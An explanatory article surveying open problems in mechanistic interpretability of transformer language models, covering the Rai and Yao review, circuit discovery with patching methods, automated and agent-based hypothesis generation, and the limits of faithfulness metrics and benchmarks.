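# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability identified by Ziyu Yao and co-authors

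## What is the review, and which open problems does it list?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Training adjusts a language model's millions or billions of numbers so that together they predict the next word well, but it produces no explanation of what any of them does. Researchers try to reverse-engineer the model, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

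*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* surveys the field for newcomers and ends with a list of open problems. The first version appeared in July 2024, and a 2025 revision changed the list considerably. Daking Rai, the first author, and Ziyu Yao, both of George Mason University, are the corresponding authors. Their co-authors are Yilun Zhou of Salesforce Research, Shi Feng of George Washington University and Abulhair Saparov of Purdue University.

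Rai and colleagues organize their review by what a researcher wants to find out, while two other surveys from 2024 go through the field one technique at a time. The review has parts on features (what information a model holds), circuits (how the model uses it) and universality (whether the answer carries over to another model). For each part, the review gives a workflow and the tools that suit each step. Rai and colleagues call it a beginner's roadmap, and the tutorial Yao gave at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, follows it.

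Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. The name once distinguished the field from methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but people had studied model internals before anyone used the name, and some researchers complain that newer researchers are rediscovering earlier findings. In the 2025 revision, Rai and colleagues define the field broadly as any work that aims to describe a model's internals. Their open problems therefore also apply to older techniques such as probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to detect some property in a model's activations.

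### Parts of a model and ways of testing them

The review is about transformers, the design behind most current language models. GPT-2, the model in the example below, reads text from left to right and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). For each token a transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, and refines it layer by layer. Every layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector:

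h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads add, and f(l) is what the feed-forward sublayer adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. Because each component only adds to a shared vector, a head in a late layer can use what a head in a much earlier layer added.

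An activation is the output of any of these parts on a particular input. Researchers look in activations for features, which are properties of the input that a human can understand. Given the token "dog", a model's activations might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Many neurons (single entries in an activation) don't correspond to a single feature, because they respond to unrelated things, such as French text and Base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The leading explanation is that models store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

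A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo the mixing. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the original activation from that list. Training rewards both an accurate rebuild and a sparse list. If this works, each entry in the list represents one feature, and a person or another language model labels it after reading the texts that activate it.

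Knowing a model's features doesn't explain how the model uses them. To find out, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their connections as edges, and look for a circuit, which is the part of the graph that carries out a particular behaviour. One of the simplest known circuits has two attention heads and continues repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, with the surname split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Mr D" then appears again, the model should predict "urs". One head records that "urs" followed "D" the first time, and the other uses that record to raise the logit of "urs".

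Universality is the extent to which the same features and circuits appear in different models and tasks. It matters because most of the detailed work uses small models such as GPT-2, and the findings carry over to larger systems only if the circuits recur. Otherwise, researchers have to analyze each model from scratch. The evidence that Rai and colleagues collect is mixed. One team found that only 1 to 5% of neurons matched across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, but comparisons of SAE features have found much more similarity.

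Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Mary", but completes it with "Tom" when Tom's name replaces Mary's in the sentence. If copying a component's activation from the Tom run into the Mary run makes the model more likely to output "Tom", that component carried information about the name.

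### Finding the circuit that completes "Mary"

Rai and colleagues illustrate the workflow for circuits with a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, one of the first of its kind. Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John".

The workflow begins with choosing a behaviour the model is good at, because a model that mostly fails at a task may have no consistent mechanism to find. GPT-2 Small does well on sentences of this kind, so Wang and colleagues generated a set of them that follow the same pattern.

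They then defined the graph. Its nodes were attention heads, with the same head at two positions in the sentence counted as two nodes. They left out the feed-forward sublayers, the normalisation steps and the embedding matrices. This made the search manageable, but it also meant that the circuit couldn't include anything the feed-forward sublayers do for the task.

Wang and colleagues found the important heads using path patching, a form of activation patching that alters a signal only along one chosen route through the graph. They altered the route from each head to the output and measured the change in the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". The gap is a better measure than the logit of "Mary" alone, because a component that raises both logits equally doesn't affect which name the model favors. They counted a head as important if the gap changed a lot, and identified 26 such heads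 out of 144.

At that point they had identified the 26 heads but did not know what any of them did. They plotted which tokens head 9 in layer 9 attended to and saw that it attended strongly to "Mary". From this they guessed that the head copies whatever name it attends to into the output, and called it a name mover head.

Wang and colleagues tested two predictions of this guess. If the head is responsible for the right answer, more attention to the correct name should go with a higher logit for that name, and it did, with a correlation above 0.81. If the head copies, it should do so for any name it is given. To check this, they simulated a head that puts all its attention on one name. They took the name's vector from early in the model, multiplied it by the matrices the head applies to what it attends to, and converted the result into logits. The "copy score" is how often the original name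 was among the top five tokens. Name mover heads scored above 95%, and average heads below 20%.

That is a wide gap, and the two tests complement each other. The correlation could have come from another component whose activity rises and falls with the head's attention. The copy score rules out a head that cannot copy, but it measures what the head would do with perfect attention, which is an artificial condition. Together, the tests make a good case for one role in a circuit of 26 heads. The other roles needed their own guesses and tests. Finally, Wang and colleagues assessed the whole circuit for faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run alone), completeness (whether it includes every component the model uses) and minimality (whether it needs all its components).

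### Four problems in July 2024, six in 2025

Most of the problems that Rai and colleagues called unsolved in July 2024 appear in this example. The first on their list is automated hypothesis generation. Software can do much of the testing, but a person had to look at an attention plot and come up with the idea of copying. With a large model and a complicated behaviour, people could well run out of ideas before they have explained every component.

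The next open problem is interpreting large models and how models perform complex tasks. Critics call the focus on easy cases "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The criticism fits the study by Wang and colleagues rather well, since they deliberately chose name completion for being a simple, algorithmic task. Most other studies also use small models, and because the evidence on universality is mixed, nobody can assume that their results hold for large ones.

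On practical utility, Rai and colleagues complain that researchers in the field often point to an application in their papers but seldom check whether another method would do the same job better. They name one exception, a study by Marks and colleagues, who improved how well a classifier generalises and beat several baselines.

The last problem on the July list is the lack of standard benchmarks and metrics. Nobody knows the true circuit for name completion in GPT-2 Small, so researchers can't check their proposed circuits against it, and each group evaluates its work with its own metrics. One proposed remedy is to compile a known program into a transformer and test whether a method can recover it. A method that passes this test could still fail on a model that learned its mechanisms through training.

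The 2025 revision has six headings. Three of them are new, and one of the old four has gone.

| Problem | July 2024 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hypothesis generation | First | Fourth |
| Complex tasks and large models | Second | No heading of its own |
| Practical utility | Third | Second |
| Standard benchmarks and metrics | Fourth | Third |
| Better techniques | – | First |
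| Generalising beyond the original objects of study | – | Fifth |
| Human-AI collaboration | – | Sixth |

The authors split the topic of complex tasks and large models in two. The streetlight complaint and the worry about small models are now under practical utility, while the resources needed to run the methods on larger models and harder behaviours are covered under the new heading on techniques. This makes some sense, because the two halves call for different remedies. A more efficient method would need fewer resources, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from choosing toy problems.

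The review also lists several other problems with techniques. People still have to interpret the results of SAEs and interventions, which introduces subjectivity and makes findings harder to reproduce. Researchers also tend to use one technique at a time, though combining techniques might offset the weaknesses of each. Some techniques have known flaws. For example, a probe can show that a property correlates with an activation, but not that the model uses that property.

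Under the fifth heading, Rai and colleagues question whether features, as the field defines them, are the right thing to look for. Finding that a model's activations encode "kill" is of limited use for safety. It would be more useful to find out whether they encode a whole proposition, something closer to "I support killing humans" or "I oppose killing humans". Rai and colleagues cite early work on how models link features together, such as linking each person to the right city when a text mentions two people and where they live.

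The sixth heading concerns people who work with an AI system and must decide when to rely on it. Earlier explanations, which highlighted the important words in an input, mostly failed to help these human-AI teams, which often did worse than the AI alone. Rai and colleagues suspect that those explanations were too shallow and that explaining the model's internal mechanism might work better, but they add that hardly anyone has tried it.

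The authors also sound more hopeful about safety in the revision. In July 2024 they wrote that the exact role of mechanistic interpretability in AI safety was unclear. In the 2025 text, they replaced that sentence with a description of research that monitors a model's internal activations for signs of harmful behaviour.

The closing list leaves out some problems that Yao and co-authors consider open. In the part on findings, they call universality a crucial open problem. They also ask, in the revision, for more research on whether models really store features as directions in activation space, an assumption behind both SAEs and probes.

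Faithfulness and completeness have no heading in either version. In July 2024 Rai and colleagues covered them in a section on evaluation. In 2025 the two criteria appear among the steps of circuit research, and related doubts appear in the findings on SAEs, which reconstruct activations imperfectly and may capture only a fraction of a model's features. The heading on benchmarks is the closest to the subject, since it is hard to be sure how faithful an explanation is without a known correct answer to compare it with. The revision's closing list mentions the faithfulness of mechanistic explanations as a strength under human-AI collaboration, where the authors think these explanations could be the most faithful available because the methods behind them are mostly causal. But under the heading on techniques they warn that interventions, which supply the causal evidence, often push a model into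 states unlike those that occurred in training.

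## Can the methods scale to large models, and can the analysis be automated?

Rai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that mechanistic interpretability can keep up with language models. The methods need a lot of computing power, people have to interpret the results, and most findings come from small models doing simple tasks, so they may not hold for other models and tasks.

### What it costs to patch every component

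GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward sublayers, so a researcher who treats each as one node has 156 nodes to test. Activation patching alters one node at a time and reruns the model, which takes 156 patched runs for every pair of prompts, plus the ordinary runs that supply the activations. For a model this small, 156 runs take little compute. Testing every node separately at each of the 14 tokens in the sentence about Mary and John raises the count to 2,184. Testing individual neurons requires far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each node would need its own run.

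Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the technique, which grew out of a project at Anthropic. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt and then does one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how a small change in each number would affect the result. The estimate for any component is then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

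Here a is the component's activation in the run under study, a′ is its activation in the other run, and M is the score of interest, such as the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". The last term is the slope of M as a changes. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover all 156 nodes, or all 2,184. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes' worth. For GPT-2 XL, a larger version with 1,200 heads, Nanda estimates that the method reduces compute about 30,000-fold if the researcher wants every head at every position in a 100-token prompt.

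The formula assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations, so it is inaccurate where the change is not linear. Nanda tested it on the name-completion circuit and found good estimates for the outputs of single attention heads. The estimates were bad for a token's whole vector and for the first feed-forward sublayer, where a patch changes a lot at once.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which the estimate misses components that matter:

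- **Saturated attention.** A head turns raw scores into attention weights with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. If the head already gives one token nearly all its attention, the slope there is almost zero. The estimate is then almost zero too, even when the real patch would move the attention somewhere else.
- **Cancellation.** A component may push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimated total much smaller than the true one.

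Their improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which breaks up the cancellation. Missing an important component in this way does more harm than a false alarm, because researchers can patch the top-ranked components directly and discard those that don't matter, but they won't check a component far down the list.

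In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in these estimates by comparing them with direct patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. They used open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters and TransformerLens, Nanda's interpretability library. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% for name completion and 53% for recalling facts. One attention head in GPT-2 that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by direct patching and 27th by the estimate.

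Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. Their correction adds a second-order term to account for how the slope changes. This cut the name-completion error on Llama-3.1-8B to about 8%, and to under 4% when they split the change into five steps. For factual recall, the five-step version reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

It is also unclear when the correction would be useful, since by Zhang and Wang's own accounting it takes two backward passes per head, while patching that head directly takes one forward pass and gives the true answer. Their warning score, which flags estimates that look unreliable, may be more useful. On a model with 410 million parameters, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were right. A researcher could then patch the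 flagged components directly.

### Searching for whole circuits

Describing a circuit requires knowing which components feed into which, as well as which components are important. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for these connections. ACDC works backwards from the model's output. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one at a time by replacing the signal on each with its value from a corrupted prompt and measuring how much further the output probabilities shift. If the extra shift is below a threshold the researcher chose, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

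Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But it is sensitive to its settings. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, it did badly when it replaced signals with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It also needs a separate run for every connection it tests, which rules it out for large models.

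Edge attribution patching (EAP) eliminates those runs. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the gradient formula to connections, ranked them by estimated effect and kept the top ones. In two of three tasks, EAP came closer than ACDC to the circuits people had found by hand. This is surprising because the estimates were poor. On a small model, they correlated weakly with the results of direct patching (an R² of 0.27) and tended to be too large by a factor of about two.

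A likely explanation is that finding a circuit only requires ranking the important connections above the rest, and a crude score can be accurate enough for that. The circuits that people found by hand are also an imperfect standard for comparison, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, so that ACDC, which needs more compute, runs on a much smaller graph.

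EAP fails completely when the slope is zero. This happens if the researcher scores a patch by how far the output moves from the original output, since that distance is at its minimum before any change. A variant called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points on the way from one input to the other. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends five points, which makes the method five times slower than EAP, though it still takes little compute. In tests on three tasks, three or more points gave circuits of similarly high faithfulness, while two points gave an unfaithful circuit for the task with the years. EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, but its scores for individual connections still don't match direct patching well.

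Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs extend this approach from heads to features. The nodes are features like those SAEs extract, and the edges show how much one feature contributes to another on a particular prompt. Using features makes the graph easier to read but adds another possible source of error. Zhang and Wang point out that an SAE has its own nonlinearity, and they leave measuring its effect on gradient estimates to future work.

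### Does an explanation of a small model hold for a large one?

The usual workflow favours the easy cases that prompted the "streetlight" criticism. It needs a behaviour that the model performs reliably, a pair of prompts that differ in one detail, and an answer that a single score can capture. Name completion meets these conditions, but planning a long piece of work and writing a program don't. So a run of successes may reflect which behaviours researchers chose to study more than how explainable the models are. Of the seven well-known circuits that Rai and colleagues list, six come from GPT-2 Small, toy transformers or a model with 70 million parameters. Only the arithmetic circuit comes from a model with billions of parameters, Llama3-8B.

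Researchers had reasons to start with narrow tasks. Conmy and colleagues argue that a clearly defined behaviour isolates one algorithm, while a vague one gives a mixture of circuits that nobody can untangle. The methods do run on large models. In 2023 Lieberum and colleagues located the circuit that Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions, but this is another narrow task, with a one-letter answer. Nanda adds that, at any model size, patching explains a component only on the kind of text the researcher chose, so the heads in the name-completion circuit could do something quite different on other text.

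The criticism still applies. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, citing examples from 2021 to 2025.

The studies of universality that Rai and colleagues collected, mostly from 2023 and 2024, don't settle whether small models represent large ones well. Only 1 to 5% of neurons matched across GPT-2 models, but neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. If each model spreads its features over neurons differently, two models could share most of their features but hardly any neurons. That would explain why SAE features match much better.

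The results on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) are harder to dismiss. Zhong and colleagues found that two models trained on this task from different starting values can develop qualitatively different circuits. Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation in models trained on a related algebraic task. In language models, however, heads that continue repeated text have been found repeatedly. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads for name completion and for comparing years emerge after about the same amount of training text in models of different sizes. Perhaps individual parts recur more reliably than whole procedures, but the two sets of results come from such different models that it is hard to be sure.

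A newer method, presented in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), learns to project the importance scores of components in a small model onto a larger one, using the faithfulness of the resulting circuit as the training signal. It worked best from a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. In some settings the transferred circuit was more faithful than one found by scoring the large model's components directly. Transfer was weaker across larger gaps in size and on Qwen-2.5 models. The method also transfers only nodes, not the connections between them. Success with a threefold increase in size is encouraging, but the largest models are about a hundred times bigger than the 3-billion-parameter model, and the weaker transfer across larger gaps suggests that reaching them in a single step may be difficult.

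### Testing guesses and making them

Even a perfect circuit search finds only the components and their connections, without explaining what each component does. ACDC automates one step of the workflow, and Conmy and colleagues leave that explanation to future research. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) identifies the lack of explanation as the major downside of automated circuit methods.

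This is why Rai and colleagues see hypothesis generation as the bottleneck. Researchers have standard ways to test a hypothesis, such as that a head copies names, but these don't help them come up with one. In causal scrubbing, for example, the researcher writes down which activations should be irrelevant if the hypothesis is right, swaps them for activations from other inputs, and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

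Researchers automated the labelling of single neurons first. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that uses GPT-4 to write the labels and also to score them:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation shown for each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "French text".
2. A model that sees only this explanation and some further text predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
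3. The score is how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

The scoring tests a label without a human judge. A label that is too broad will predict activity where there is none, and one that is too narrow will miss some. But the score depends only on when the neuron is active, so it would be just as high if nothing later in the model used the neuron's output. A single short label also doesn't suit a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers now apply the same procedure to SAE features.

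### Agents that propose and test explanations

More recent systems use agents, which are language models that can run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that both explains known features and searches for new ones. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) is given one circuit component, such as head 8 in layer 6, along with example prompts and patching tools. It is instructed to propose two to five hypotheses whenever new results come in, test them by patching, and try prompts from outside the original set. Wang and colleagues needed a person to do this step by looking at an attention plot.

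*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested several language models as agents in a system called HYVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"). The system starts from a circuit that researchers have already located and goes through rounds of observing, guessing and testing. The agents produced useful explanations, although no model was the best throughout. With the stronger models, the first hypotheses were usually well grounded in the evidence, and most of the failures came during validation.

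Rai and colleagues expected nearly the opposite. Existing software for testing hypotheses runs tests that someone else has designed. An agent has to decide which experiment would distinguish two hypotheses, write the code for it and interpret the result correctly, and this is apparently where it makes mistakes. If the finding holds up, generating hypotheses is no longer the main bottleneck for the stronger models.

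Descriptions of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads have been public since 2022, so they may be in an agent's training data, and the agent may recall them instead of working them out. The HYVE paper warns that this inflates agents' scores and hides how well they reason. A good first guess about a famous circuit is therefore weak evidence that an agent can analyze circuits. Agents would have to be tested on circuits that nobody has described, where it is also harder to tell whether their answers are right.

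*Mechanist* (August 2026) automates more of the process. A person supplies a topic. One agent turns it into hypotheses, and another chooses the data, models and measurements, then runs the experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods. The system checks the evidence and revises its hypotheses or experiments. Its four case studies, in which all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, range from discovering risky behaviours to changing them through the mechanisms behind them. They show that such a system can get from a topic to a finished study, though four successes can't show how often it would arrive at a convincing but wrong explanation.

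*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that current mechanistic tools gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Its example is activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can also work from behaviour alone, by prompting a model and studying its replies, and this may already give them most of the information they need for the tasks in these tests. In that case, automation would make it easier to find out what a model does but would not help much to explain how it does it.

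In July 2026 George Mason University announced that Yao had won a CAREER award, a grant from the US National Science Foundation, worth $674,100 over five years. According to the university's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood*, her team will study how language models apply a programming language's syntax, retrieve knowledge and reason about the task when they write code. Yao also plans a framework that uses AI to automate much of the work of designing experiments, collecting signals from inside the model and analysing them.

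Code generation is a better test than name completion because people use it every day and programs are many tokens long. It is also much harder to reduce to a pair of prompts and a single score. Yao says that leading models may have hundreds of billions of parameters and that interpretability research "has not caught up", because many of the traditional methods can't run efficiently on them.

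## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful and complete?

Researchers have to check every explanation, whether a person or an agent proposed it. For circuits, Rai and colleagues use the same three criteria as Wang and colleagues: faithfulness (the circuit matches the full model when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit), completeness (it includes every relevant part of the model) and minimality (it includes no unnecessary parts). Without minimality, the other two would be easy to meet, because the full model itself counts as a faithful and complete circuit.

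### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, score faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is the same measurement, such as the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", and the baseline is its value when every component is ablated. Suppose the gap is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the baseline and 3.1 for the circuit. The score is then (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or about 0.87. Dividing 3.1 by 3.5 would give 0.89, but a circuit with no components would then score 0.14. A score above 1 is a bad sign, because the circuit's gap in favor of "Mary" is then larger than the full model's.

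A circuit can score perfectly on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and either is enough on its own. A circuit containing only head A scores 1. But if a researcher removes head A from both the full model and the circuit, the model still gives the right answer through head B, while the circuit fails.

In the 2024 version of their review, Rai and colleagues suggested testing whether a circuit is complete by removing all of it from the model. If the behaviour survives, something outside the circuit can also produce it, so the circuit is incomplete. The 2025 revision instead describes a test by Wang and colleagues, who removed random parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model and checked that the two still behaved alike.

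Both tests would detect the missing head B. But suppose that A and B both depend on an earlier head, C, and that the proposed circuit consists of C and A. Removing the whole circuit removes C, which destroys the behaviour, so the 2024 test doesn't detect that B is missing. The 2025 test can detect this if researchers remove A alone. They could still miss the problem, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets and they can try only a sample.

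Backup heads also make tests of minimality unreliable. If a circuit correctly includes both A and B, removing either one changes nothing, so a test that removes one component at a time would count both as unnecessary.

### The choice of ablation

The results of all these tests depend on what replaces the missing activation. Zeros and random noise are arbitrary, and perhaps unlike any activation that occurred in training, so a drop in performance may come from the strange value and not from the loss of the component. An average is usually closer to normal, but if a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real activation lies. Resampling avoids this problem by taking the component's value from another real input, though that value may still not fit the other activations in the run.

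The choice of replacement also affects what counts as part of the task. Averaging and resampling remove only the information that differs between prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, the information that a name comes next remains. Zeros remove that information too, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include the components that detect that a name is needed.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the name-completion circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit gap. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated components or connections, whether they used averages or resampled values, and whether they ablated at every token. Scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher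 logit, to above 100%. Ablating connections at specific tokens, the method that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit and the model behave differently. Published scores are also hard to compare because the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different methods.

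The same problem explains why ACDC did better on compiled transformers when it replaced activations with zeros than when it used values from corrupted prompts. One of these transformers computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with its value from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues left it out, ACDC and two other search methods recovered the circuit perfectly using values from other inputs. So even when researchers know the program, they can't say which circuit is correct until they choose an ablation method.

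### Is there only one explanation?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether several incompatible explanations could all pass the usual tests. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways.

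They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could implement them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The 85 circuits are weaker evidence of ambiguity than the hundreds of readings of a single circuit, because a small working circuit and a larger one that contains it count separately. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave only one either. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

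Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. That gives some hope for language models, which use the same components for many tasks. These networks are so unlike language models that it is hard to know which results carry over, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

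Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether repeating a search gives the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 Small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model on three tasks, which were completing names, comparing years, and matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and reran the search on each.

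Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 100 connections each shared 60 (an invented figure), the overlap would be 60/140, or about 0.43. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change they tried, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different search settings.

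Gradient estimates such as EAP contribute to this instability but are not its only cause. When the researchers calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on name completion, the effects still varied a lot from prompt to prompt. A published circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample, and the researchers recommend routinely reporting how much it changes when the data are resampled. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further by guaranteeing that a circuit's structure will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. This would make circuits more reproducible, although a search could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

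### Checking features

For features, researchers mostly rely on proxies. They judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations, and a probe by its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. Both measure what information an activation contains, but the model may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct nearly all of an activation and still lose the small part that determines the next token, because reconstruction error measures the size of a mistake, not its effect on the output. It can also reconstruct activations accurately from features that reflect patterns in its training text but play no part in the model's computation.

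Rai and colleagues describe two ways to bring explanations closer to what the model uses. Braun and colleagues train SAEs to preserve the model's output when the reconstructed activation replaces the original, rather than to reproduce the activation itself. Other researchers change a feature's value while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

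### Benchmarks with and without a known answer

Rai and colleagues want standard benchmarks because, without a ground truth, each group uses its own measures and comparisons are inconsistent. Tracr, the tool by Lindner and colleagues that compiled the transformers in the ACDC tests, provides a ground truth, but each of its transformers runs only one short program. In a trained model, the same components serve many tasks, neurons mix several features, and there may be backups like head B. A method could pass the Tracr test only because those complications are missing.

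RAVEL, by Huang and colleagues, tests features in ordinary trained models, using facts about cities. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the features that encode a city's country. Replacing their values for Paris with those for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the continent or the language. The researcher knows what the answers should be without knowing how the model works. Passing the test shows that the researcher can control one fact separately from the others, but it shows little about how the model retrieves that fact.

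MIB, which includes RAVEL, covers circuits as well as features. Its main tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues ran them on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), leaving out combinations of task and model that were unsuitable or required too much compute.

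They compared methods for finding circuits by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculating the average distance from a perfect score of 1. Using all ten sizes stops researchers from picking the one that suits their method. They also trained a separate model to complete names using a known circuit. They scored methods on that model by the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

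| Method | Distance, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) | Recovery of known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection directly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, replacing signals with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
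| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

*The distances are for name completion.*

EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Its distance on Llama-3.1 was 0.01 for name completion but 0.22 for the harder science questions, which supports the criticism that familiar, simple tasks make the methods look better than they are. Faithfulness also corresponds only partly to recovery of the known circuit, since EAP with averages recovers that circuit better than EAP-IG with steps between inputs, but its circuits in the other models are much less faithful. With only one known circuit, it is hard to tell whether this holds generally.

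The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a particular concept in a model's activations, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. If they have found it, replacing it with the corresponding value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. No method found convincing evidence of a carried 1, and the models may not add this way.

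Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the best method on most tasks. It trains on the proposed concept to find directions in the activations that represent it. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the concept was the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, the average success rate on Gemma-2 was 77% for DAS, 63% for neurons and 51% for SAE features. This is a poor result for SAEs, although the test covers only concepts that researchers chose in advance, and people also use SAEs to find features that nobody thought to look for.

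*SAEBench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing SAEs. One of its tests checks whether a few features are enough to identify a property such as the language of a text. Another trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features linked to gender. The benchmark also includes RAVEL and a test of automatically written labels.

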